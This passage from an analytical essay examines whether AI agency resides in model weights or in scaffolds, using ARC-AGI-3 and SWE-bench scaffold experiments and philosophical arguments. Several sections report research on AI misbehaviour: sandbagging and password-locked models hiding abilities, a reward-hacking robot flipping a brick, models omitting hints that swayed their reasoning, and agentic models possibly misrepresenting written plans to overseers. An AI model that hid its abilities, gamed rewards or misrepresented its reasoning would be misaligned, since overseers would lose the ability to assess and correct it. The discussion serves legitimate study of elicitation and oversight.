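| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning effort helps a great deal on the standard scaffold but hardly at all on the adapter, as one would expect if the model on the standard scaffold spends much of its effort working out the game again at each move. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the gain may come mostly from preserving the conversation itself.

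OpenAI had already described the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% officially. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That limit fits at most about 42 grids, since each grid has 4,096 cells. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

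The fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%. People sometimes compare the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, but those two scores come from different sets of games. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as harder, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize describes the semi-private games as easier than the public ones. OpenAI is an interested party because the settings it recommends are features of its own product. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

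Whether the adapter removed an obstacle or added a competence depends on the baseline. The features ARC Prize describes supply no rule, goal or strategy, and they carry only information from the game or the model between requests. But a bare model retains nothing between calls, so both scaffolds add memory to it, and the adapter adds more. If the baseline is instead one unbroken conversation, the standard scaffold removes some of the memory the model would have had.

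The unbroken conversation seems the better baseline because OpenAI says it trains its models that way, and the weights got whatever abilities they have from training. On that baseline, the standard scaffold was masking part of an ability to learn new games. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the agent view on ARC-AGI-3, because the games were unpublished, the adapter's features were not specific to them, and ARC Prize by default gives models no extra tools such as code execution. However, the preserved reasoning is opaque, so outsiders can't inspect what the adapter passes along. Compaction also does more than undo a deletion, because it lets a system continue past the point where any single call would run out of room, and that reach belongs to the model and the scaffold together.

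Richer scaffolds are harder to describe as only revealing what the model could already do. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort in the official scaffold and added one feature at a time, on the public games.

| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, with grids as text | 13.33 |
| Images in place of text | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
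| One continuous conversation, compacted when full | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes, and advice to build a revisable model of the game | 70.05 |
| A store of every past frame, with a tool for viewing and enlarging them | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

Han and colleagues call the scaffold "purely mechanical" because it contains no trained model and only carries out requests. Most of the steps change what the model can see or remember, but the fifth includes a little advice on method, and the last gives the model exact measurements that its own vision may not provide. The gain from each feature also depends on the order in which features are added, so a feature doesn't reveal a fixed amount of ability. Switching from text to images added 34 points at the start, but the finished scaffold does about as well with text grids as with images.

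Claude Opus 5 is a useful test case because several groups built very different scaffolds around it. NVIDIA reports that its agent system, AVO, scored 100.00 with Opus 5 on the public games and completed all 183 levels. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that watches for stagnation and can redirect the main agent. In its summary, NVIDIA describes raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline, which matches the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA cautions that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and the evaluation set-up also changed. Han and colleagues calculate that Opus 5 scores 40.68 on the public games with the official scaffold.

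The supervisor can't have been essential, since VISTA has none and also reached 100.00 with Opus 5. Wu's scaffold, which has the agent write a simulation of each game and test it against past moves, reached 100.00 too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same score for a general agent loop with shell and file tools, in which the model wrote 734 scripts of its own across the 25 games. These scaffolds share the model and some lasting record of the game so far. Several groups got these results in different ways, so it is hard to credit any one group's engineering. Rodionov's study supports the same conclusion. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level without the persistent simulation, the prompts to simplify it or the checking programs that he had added for weaker models, although the version with all three still scored higher.

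All of these scores come from public games that the builders could study, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating such scores as progress towards general intelligence. Wu's figures come from final replays after development on the same games, so they don't measure performance on unfamiliar games. The games may also have been in the newer models' training data. That would weaken the claim that a model learned the games from scratch, but it would have little effect on the agent view, because anything a model learned in training is also in its weights.

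If a model could write the scaffold it needs, the objection that scaffolds add competence would be much weaker. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, gave models a minimal code repository and a fixed coding tool and had each one build its own ARC-AGI-3 scaffold. Across 27 independent attempts, the scaffolds scored anywhere from zero to nearly perfect. After two rounds of revision, the average on 20 games that the models had not used for feedback rose by only 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Some models, then, can build the scaffold they need, but far from reliably, and this is weaker than already having the ability. More strikingly, Wu reports that agents rebuilt a scaffold he had removed for a control run, but leaked files spoiled that control, so the agents may have had something to copy.

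### Missed steps and lucky runs in software repair

Agents often fail at a task even though they can carry out every step of it. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) found that coding agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes too early, so the evaluator received an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised one agent's pass rate by over 2%. In data-science tasks, agents often judged a statistical model by its accuracy on its own training data. The language model could hold back some data for testing, but it didn't do so reliably unless the scaffold included a rule about it.

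On Harding and Sharadin's account, these models would probably count as having the individual skills. It is less clear that they would count as able to do the whole task, since knowing when to use a skill is a large part of agency, and the rule supplied that knowledge. It also matters where the rules came from. In ReCreate, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, studied the failures of GPT-5-mini and rewrote its scaffold. The average score over 13 settings reached 66.15, against 60.62 for the best competing method. When GPT-5-mini did the rewriting itself, the results failed to beat human-designed scaffolds in most domains, so part of the ability that the Opus-written scaffold seemed to reveal in GPT-5-mini was advice from the stronger model.

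Chance also affects which issues each scaffold resolves. Suppose one model runs in five scaffolds on the same set of software issues. The best scaffold resolves 150 issues, 180 are resolved by at least one scaffold, and only 50 are resolved by all five. Model outputs vary from run to run, so repeated runs of a single scaffold would also increase the number of issues resolved at least once. An issue that a system fixes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of being fixed at least once in five runs, and a 0.2% chance of being fixed in all five. The 180 therefore can't simply be read as the model's true capacity, with each scaffold revealing a different part of it. Without five runs of the best scaffold for comparison, nobody could tell how many of the extra 30 issues needed a different scaffold and how many needed another try.

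*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) includes a control of this kind for ARC-AGI-3. In one condition, the agent keeps playing and revising its strategy until the budget runs out, while its scaffold stays fixed. Agents whose scaffolds changed during the run still did clearly better, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain on that benchmark.

### When the hidden ability is known to be there

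In all these cases, the only evidence for the hidden ability is that it appeared under some scaffold. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which avoid this circularity, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They therefore knew the ability was in the weights, and could test whether someone without the password would find it.

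Further training usually unlocked the hidden skills, and a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore them fully. Training on one locked skill could also release others, even some behind a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the experimenters could score answers but had no demonstrations. The methods were less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a serious limitation if a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people testing it.

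In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting alone could still recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but on a code-generation task, only further training recovered the ability from these models. Failure to elicit an ability with prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. By extension, the same is true of failure with a scaffold, since a scaffold can't change the weights either.

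These experiments establish that a model can have an ability it doesn't show, which some proponents of the tool view are reluctant to accept, but not that agency is such an ability. The model had the locked skills because someone put them there and then trained it to conceal them, whereas nobody trained Astra to play badly on the standard scaffold.

They do suggest a better version of the argument's second step. A handful of demonstrations can't teach a weak model to program, so when a handful restores full performance, most of the skill must have been present already. The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. The less a scaffold tells the model about the task, and the more it improves performance, the more of that improvement must come from the weights. By this measure, the Provider Adapter is good evidence of latent capacity, the rules in ReCreate are weaker evidence, and the replay scaffold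 is not evidence.

Even then, improvement alone can mislead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers including a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to distinguish models that were deliberately underperforming from ordinary ones. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes also improved the ordinary models, which had not been hiding any ability.

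## Agency as a property of the whole system: the argument from engineering

The tool view starts with what a builder has to add to a set of weights before anything happens. No single text lays out the whole argument, but its parts appear in the work of Narayanan and Kapoor, Eric Drexler and several groups of engineers. Put together, they go like this:

1. A bare model starts nothing.
2. Engineers supply the goal, the loop, the memory and the permissions.
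3. Whatever decides whether and how a system acts is where its agency lies.
4. So agency is designed, and a designer can withhold it.

The first two premises describe how the software works, and they are mostly true. The argument depends mainly on the third, which engineering detail cannot establish because it is a claim about what it means for agency to be located somewhere.

### What a builder has to add

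Starting a task is a poor test of agency. In Anthropic's example of a system that looks for bug reports every hour, a timer starts the work, but nobody thinks the timer is the agent. A firefighter asleep at the station is still an agent, even though he starts nothing until the alarm rings.

A supporter of the tool view can reply that the firefighter keeps her aims while she sleeps, whereas a bare model doesn't keep the goal of a task between calls. This reply works well for task goals but less well for standing inclinations, such as a tendency to keep trying after a failure, because training can put those in the weights, where they stay when no program is running.

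Narayanan and Kapoor give the second premise its best support in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They accept the "bitter lesson" for AI methods, which is that general methods using more computing power eventually beat those built on human expertise, but they deny that it has ever come close to being true of products. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, yet they still write the business logic, interface and other components by hand, which can come to around a million lines of code.

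*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives another example, which is less helpful to the tool view. It describes GPT-5 as a shift in emphasis from models to products. Hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, and GPT-5's automatic model switcher raised their use dramatically without making them any better at thinking. A supporter of the agent view could cite the same episode as a case of models having unused capacity.

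A large amount of code can also contribute little agency. Much of a recommender system's code has nothing to do with choosing actions, and Lieret and colleagues needed only about 60 lines for a capable coding agent. Engineers also supply the weights, by training them, so the fact that people made the agency doesn't show where it lies. To place it in the scaffold, defenders of the tool view need to identify something the scaffold contributes that the weights don't.

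Permissions are the best candidate. Given the same model and request, one scaffold lets the system delete a customer database and another doesn't. A scaffold can also supply far more than this. In *On the future of language models*, Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that someone could in principle rebuild any older, hand-written AI program inside a scaffold, so the model doesn't limit what the whole system can do. How far the second premise holds therefore depends on the scaffold, which might run whatever command the model outputs or be able to do the job with hardly any help from the model.

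### Causing a process and being part of it

The third premise looks doubtful when applied to people. An employer decides whether an employee works, gives her a goal and a computer, and controls which doors her pass opens, but the employee still has her own agency and makes most of the choices. The premise also gives no rule for dividing agency when one part of a system determines whether an action happens and another determines how. In the main.py case, the scaffold determines whether a command runs, while the model determines which command it is.

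The natural reply is that the employee was an agent before she took the job, whereas a bare model isn't one. On this view, a scaffold is less like an employer than like a part of the agent. Whether that is right depends on when a piece of equipment is part of a mental process rather than only one of its causes, a question philosophers of mind have argued over since the 1990s.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that minds can include things outside the body. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down anything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that a process that would count as cognitive inside the head should also count as cognitive outside it. Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and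 trusts what he finds there, so they treat its contents as part of his memory. They also suggest that Otto himself extends to include the notebook.

A scaffold's message history fits this account fairly well. The model receives it at every call without having to search for it, and usually treats it as true. If the same information were stored inside the network, most people would call it the model's memory.

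Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a process with being part of it. Something can influence a process constantly without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa call this confusion the coupling-constitution fallacy and illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also propose that cognition must involve states with meaning of their own. Otto's notebook fails this test because its words have meaning only by convention.

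Their warning applies to the engineering argument. A model can't run without electricity and cooling, but neither is part of any agency. So showing that a scaffold is necessary doesn't show that it is part of the agency. Their test is harder to use here, because philosophers dispute whether anything in a language model has meaning of its own. The earlier definition of agency as choosing among actions by their expected effect on a goal gives a more usable test. Under that definition, a component is part of the agency if it does some of the choosing or stores the goal and the results used in choosing.

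By this test, the message history is part of the agency and the power supply isn't. A permission prompt is mostly outside it, like a locked door, although a classifier that blocks actions because of their likely effects also does some of the choosing. So there is a good case that the agent is the whole system, including much of the scaffold. This doesn't imply that the agency belongs to the engineers, just as Otto's reliance on a notebook doesn't imply that his memories belong to whoever sold it to him.

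### A person with tools is still the agent

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human intelligence poses a problem for the tool view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, rather than our biology. From this, they argue that better AI will often improve human performance too, so AI has no fixed human level to overtake in a field like forecasting.

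A surgeon can't operate without instruments, but we still call her the agent and don't think the instruments hold part of her agency. By the same reasoning, a model's dependence on a scaffold doesn't by itself move agency from the model to the scaffold.

The analogy between a person's tools and a model's scaffold holds only in part. A person without tools still wants things, makes plans and looks for tools, but a model without a scaffold does none of this between calls. People also usually choose their own tools, while somebody else normally chooses the model's scaffold.

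A closer comparison would be an Otto who forgets everything every few minutes, with a nurse who keeps handing him the notebook, asking what to do next and then doing it. If he produced a good letter of complaint this way over an afternoon, most people would say that Otto wrote it, even though he needed the nurse. The nurse does roughly what a thin scaffold does. But we probably credit Otto partly because the complaint is his, and Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model has anything at stake. The comparison defeats the argument from dependence, but it doesn't show that a model is an agent in the way that Otto is.

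Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, because their claim is about what people with tools can achieve and whether those people can stay in control. Neither part of that claim requires an AI system's agency to lie in its scaffold.

### How a system can have more agency than its parts

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can be highly agentic even when its components are not. They build on Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agency. To have what they call functional agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes.

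Each condition comes in degrees, and Miehling and colleagues rate a language model well above a thermostat. The model keeps track of the conversation and adapts to its context, but they think it represents only correlations between prompts and responses, while a self-driving car models the effects of its steering and braking. Tools have no agency in their account.

Miehling and colleagues then suggest how interaction could make up for what the model lacks. An agent with tools can predict the result of an action, observe what happens and correct its prediction, and repeated corrections might give it a causal model. Several agents could become better at noticing mistakes by sharing their confidence in different predictions. The researchers draw these proposals mainly from psychology and neuroscience and don't test them on a working system.

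If Miehling and colleagues are right, the third premise has more support but the conclusion has less. A property that emerges from interactions may belong to the whole system without anyone having designed it. In their example, one agent breaks a task down and assigns part of it to another. Each agent only chooses how to pursue a goal it has been given, but the pair also sets goals. As the chain of subgoals gets longer, the human's original request constrains each one less. Miehling and colleagues say that such capabilities won't appear automatically and that people have to design for them, but they still conclude that looking only at models leads people to underestimate the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a far more reassuring conclusion from a similar emphasis on systems.

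### The scaffold as controller

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, offer a more technical argument for giving the scaffold the main role. They mainly want to stop leaderboards from crediting models with gains that come from scaffolds. They support their case with an experiment that varies both the model and the scaffold, and they explain the scaffold's effect with control theory, the study of systems that use measurements to keep a process on course.

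In their account, the state s<sub>t</sub> is everything in the system's context and saved memory at step t. The scaffold turns the state into an input, c(s<sub>t</sub>), and the model draws an action from a probability distribution, or policy, given that input:

a<sub>t</sub> ~ π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c(s<sub>t</sub>))

The action leads to an observation o<sub>t</sub>, such as an error message. The part of the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues call the controller then combines the state s<sub>t</sub>, the action a<sub>t</sub> and the observation o<sub>t</sub> into the next state. They call the model "open-loop", meaning that it gets no feedback of its own, because it sees only what the scaffold shows it. They conclude that adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the controller, not the model.

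In control theory, however, the controller is the part that receives a measurement and picks the action. When a thermostat heats a room, the thermostat is the controller, the furnace is the actuator, and the room is the process under control. In Zhang and colleagues' own equation, the model receives processed measurements and picks the action, so it corresponds to the thermostat. Much of what the scaffold does corresponds to a sensor, an estimator that tracks the state, and the wiring between them. Any controller is open-loop without its sensor, including a thermostat that hasn't been installed, so the model's need for the scaffold to supply feedback doesn't make the scaffold the controller.

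They also compare improving the model to fitting a bigger actuator, which won't make an open-loop system reliable. But an actuator carries out actions that something else has chosen, so the nearest thing to one in the coding agent is the shell rather than the model.

The three quantities they assign to the scaffold have a similar problem. They call a run stable if its expected distance V from the goal never increases:

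E[V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) | s<sub>t</sub>] ≤ V(s<sub>t</sub>)

The next state depends on the model's action, so the expected distance does too. Suppose V is the number of failing tests. If a model fixes one test per step with probability 0.6 and breaks one with probability 0.3, V falls by 0.3 per step on average. If a weaker model fixes one with probability 0.3 and breaks one with probability 0.5, V rises by 0.2 per step on average. Only the first run is stable, even though both models use the same scaffold.

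Context drift measures how far the context has moved from its initial contents. This depends partly on what the model writes, and some drift is desirable, since an agent fixing a bug should move from the user's request to the relevant code. Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and a corrective signal reaching the model. It does belong to the scaffold, but largely because the count starts when the scaffold detects the fault and ends before the model responds.

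Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model makes fewer errors but say the response to an error doesn't improve with the model. This is hard to believe in the case of main.py, because two models in the same scaffold would see the same error message, and the better one would be more likely to choose a command that fixes the bug.

The claim that the scaffold governs the model comes mostly from calling the scaffold the controller, but a weaker version of their argument holds. A model can't correct an error that never appears in its input, and upgrading the model doesn't change that. Some scaffolds also act as controllers in the ordinary sense, for example by detecting that the model keeps repeating an action and restoring an earlier checkpoint. Whether the results of their experiment are valid also doesn't depend on the labels.

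### An evolutionary search and a coding agent

The engineering argument works much better for some systems than for others. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, is close to an ideal case. They used it to look for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line.

In FunSearch, a person writes a function that scores candidate programs. A fixed program takes high-scoring candidates from a database and gives them to a language model, which writes a new version. The fixed program then runs the new candidate, scores it and adds it to the database if it is valid. After many rounds, the search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

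The scoring function sets the goal of the search. If random edits replaced the model, the search would be far less efficient, but it would still be a search for large cap sets. Computer scientists ran evolutionary searches of this kind long before language models existed. Replacing the scoring function would change the goal, even if the model were the same and received no information about the change, because the fixed program determines what happens to the ideas the model generates.

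The coding agent gives the opposite result. The loop would make no progress if random commands replaced the model, but the system would probably take similar steps if another thin loop replaced the scaffold. When the user asks for a fix to the ValueError, the model has to work out whether the fault lies in the function or in the code that calls it. It may decide to trace where a value comes from, a subgoal that neither the user nor the engineers chose, and then abandon it if the search turns up nothing.

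| Job | FunSearch | Thin coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the overall goal | The scoring function | The user's request, which the scaffold stores and the model interprets |
| Setting subgoals | Hardly arises | The model |
| Proposing the next step | The model | The model |
| Choosing between options | The fixed program, by score | The model |
| Detecting failure | The fixed program | The model, from results that the scaffold returns |
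| Stopping | The fixed program or its operators | The model's output, under the scaffold's rule |

For FunSearch, the third premise points clearly to the scaffold. However, the whole search is a marginal case of agency under the definition used here, because the fixed program selects candidates by their measured scores and hardly predicts anything. For the coding agent, the same premise points mostly to the model when the question is how the system acts, and mostly to the scaffold when the question is whether it can act at all. The argument is therefore weakest for the systems that people most readily call agents.

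Thicker coding scaffolds fall in between. If a programmer fixes the order of the stages, has a separate program choose among several proposed repairs and lets the model write only the code, the system becomes more like FunSearch. Classifying a "coding agent" therefore requires checking which component makes each choice, because the label doesn't specify this.

### Whether a designer can withhold agency

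Eric Drexler defended a version of this conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before language-model agents existed. He argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A service could design a drug or criticise a plan without having goals beyond that task. Other services could develop new services, so even rapid progress wouldn't need one unified agent. Drexler accepted that people could build such agents but thought intelligence didn't require them.

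Language models blur the division between services, because one set of weights can do the work of many. Drexler later adapted the idea, proposing to use language models in separate roles within a larger structure. FunSearch shows that this can work, since it uses a model to find new mathematics without giving the model control over the direction of the search.

One objection is that a developer who leaves agency out of a system can't stop others from adding it. If a 60-line loop is enough, anyone who can call the model can do so. Their success wouldn't refute Drexler's claim about design, but it would mean that builders decide whether to withhold agency in each system, and that nobody can decide this once for the model.

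Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar conclusion about safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one, because the malicious part is the web page it links to. A model that writes the email has no access to the page, so it could avoid helping only by refusing to write emails. They recommend placing defences against misuse mainly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

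Another reason to expect the argument to apply less strongly to agents is that a scaffold can supply much of the missing context by letting the model open files and follow links. An agent asked to write the email and also build the web page is more likely to recognise the fraud. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe, argues that some interventions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

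External limits are also why Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a system that improves its own design to become superintelligent. Better design can't remove the bottlenecks to building and deploying the system, such as laws, slow experiments and the habits of organisations. A scaffold's permissions are different because they are outside the model but inside the system, and an engineer can change them in an afternoon. External limits may well slow an agent down, but they don't show that its agency lies in the scaffold.

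### Agents whose plans people can read

A system may be safer if its scaffold supplies much of its agency. Cotton-Barratt lists three possible sources of agency in a system built from language models. The model could be imitating an agent from its training text, further training could have selected for agency, or the scaffold could explicitly build agency in. He much prefers the last, because such a system writes out its plans in ordinary language and passes goals between its parts as text, so overseers can read the plans and edit the goals.

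He would therefore train models to give truthful and helpful answers, but not to be effective at whole tasks in the world. He would also be wary of automated searches for the scaffold that does best on one fixed task, because the resulting system might pursue that task in ways its written messages don't show.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a similar case in 2023, focusing on "language agents", which store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file. They contrast these with systems that learn from a numerical reward. When researchers wanted one such system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Researchers can tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and its model doesn't treat flipping the brick as stacking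 it.

They also quantify the benefit, starting from Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which imply a probability of about 10% that people lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, assuming that someone builds it. When they reduce those estimates sharply for language agents, the probability falls to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, it falls to 1.9%. They chose the reductions by their own judgement, so the figures illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

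The main objection is that the written plan may not drive the behaviour. Nobody fully understands the model that writes the plan, and that model could have goals or biases that the text leaves out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes explained an answer without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had swayed them.

They aren't very worried. Nobody tells the model in a language agent that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and wouldn't know how to. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to go through the memory file, where people could read it. They also tried and failed to reproduce the results of Turpin and colleagues with GPT-4.

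These replies are less convincing than they once were. Codex, for example, describes the available tools and the sandbox to its model, so the model has plenty of information about its situation. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Memory isn't always readable either. For example, OpenAI's settings for ARC-AGI-3 preserve private reasoning that outsiders can't inspect.

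A stronger defence relies on what a model can do in one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. If it can't plan much in one pass, it has to write out any long plan as text. One commenter on *On the future of language models* gave a probability above 90% that, with a concerted effort, people could use models limited in this way to build safe scaffolded agents that automate nearly all human-level alignment research. This limit would keep complex schemes out of a single hidden step, but it wouldn't guarantee that the text is honest or that developers keep it readable.

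Cotton-Barratt warns that if training has also made the model itself agentic, its written thoughts become less trustworthy, because the system might have an incentive to misrepresent its thinking. Overseers can partly check this by editing a stored plan and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes to match. If it does, the plan helps determine the system's actions rather than only recording them. But this test only covers written goals, and an inclination the model acquired in training could survive every edit to the file.

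## What experiments that swap models and scaffolds can attribute

Swapping models and scaffolds is a more direct way to find out what each contributes than arguing over which to call the controller. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran a set of models inside a set of scaffolds and compared the scores. An experiment that runs every model in every scaffold has a full factorial design. This design can separate how good the model is, how good the scaffold is and how well the two suit each other, which a single leaderboard score mixes together.

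### Splitting a score into model, scaffold and interaction

Let y<sub>ms</sub> be the average score of model m in scaffold s. It equals a sum of four parts:

y<sub>ms</sub> = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>s</sub> + γ<sub>ms</sub>

Here μ is the average of the whole grid, α<sub>m</sub> is the model's average minus μ, and β<sub>s</sub> is the scaffold's average minus μ. The remainder, γ<sub>ms</sub>, is the interaction, which is positive when a model scores higher in a scaffold than μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>s</sub>. If each pair is run several times, another term covers the differences between runs.

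*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes a case with no interaction between model and scaffold. It compares SWE-Agent, which gives the model a custom interface for editing code, with a generalist scaffold that has the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that, on 50 software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Switching to the generalist lowered both scores by 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points with either scaffold. The pattern isn't general, since the gap between scaffolds was nearly 48 points for a third model, o4-mini.

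When the grid is complete, the variance of its scores splits exactly into the same parts:

Var(y) = Var(α) + Var(β) + Var(γ)

Many experimenters report two other numbers. One is the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over the models. The other is the variance of the scores in each scaffold across models, averaged over the scaffolds. For a fixed model, α doesn't change, so its scores vary only through β and γ. The same reasoning works for a fixed scaffold, which gives:

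average variance across scaffolds = Var(β) + Var(γ)

average variance across models = Var(α) + Var(γ)

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves this and shows that a large interaction can go unnoticed if a paper reports only the ratio of the two averages. The interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so a large one pulls their ratio towards 1, while which average is larger depends only on α and β.

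### A grid in which the scaffold matters most

Zhang and colleagues used this design to test their claim that, for comparable models on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. They paired three models with three scaffolds and ran each pairing twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in order, returns raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full one also checks the work after every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

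| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.17, and its three scores differ from that mean by −5.67, −1.67 and 7.33 points, which gives a variance of 29.56. The variances across scaffolds, in the bottom row, average 18.48. The variances across models, in the last column, average 2.37, so the ratio between the two averages is 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between model and scaffold. When the interaction is separated out, the scaffold accounts for a variance of 16.67 (88% of the total), the model for 0.56 (3%) and the interaction for 1.81 (9%).

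The execution logs partly show what the better scaffolds did. In the minimal scaffold, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke other tests. The improved scaffold cut down on malformed commands and repeated exploration, and the full one flagged failed edits and test commands that tested nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moving from the minimal to the improved scaffold reduced noise and did not add to the model's knowledge, which supporters of the agent view could cite in their favor.

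The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked these three because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice more or less guarantees a small variance across models. Suppose a hypothetical fourth model scores 20, 22 and 25 in the three scaffolds. Its variance across scaffolds is 4.22, which lowers the average variance across scaffolds to 14.92. But the variance across models rises to 207.5, 243.9 and 276.3 for the three scaffolds, an average of 242.6. The ratio falls from 7.8 to about 0.06, although the scaffolds and the original nine scores are unchanged.

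Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to comparable frontier models and say that the ratio isn't universal. A company choosing between three similar products will probably gain more from improving its scaffold than from switching models. But the grid is poor evidence about how much models matter in general, because it compares only similar models.

The ratio also depends on which scaffolds are included, and it drops to about 3.3 without the minimal one. All three scaffolds limited each call to 4,096 output tokens, which may have left unusual room for improvement. Even the best score in the grid, 65.5%, is below the 74% that Lieret and colleagues report for their very thin agent, though they used the full benchmark and presumably a different model.

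Six of the nine possible comparisons between two models in two scaffolds reverse the models' order. This is weaker evidence of an interaction than it sounds, because three of the six reversals depend on a difference of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. In the first of the two runs, the models in those three comparisons tied, leaving only three reversals. The clearest is between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 and 2 points in the two simpler scaffolds, and GLM-5.1 leads by 2 points in the full one.

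### A larger grid with the opposite result

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a similar experiment on 642 coding tasks, after repairing or removing many faulty tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. They paired three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with three scaffolds and counted one attempt at each task for each pairing. The scaffolds were mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, and Pi and OpenCode, which also have tools for reading, searching and editing files.

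| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between individual attempts.

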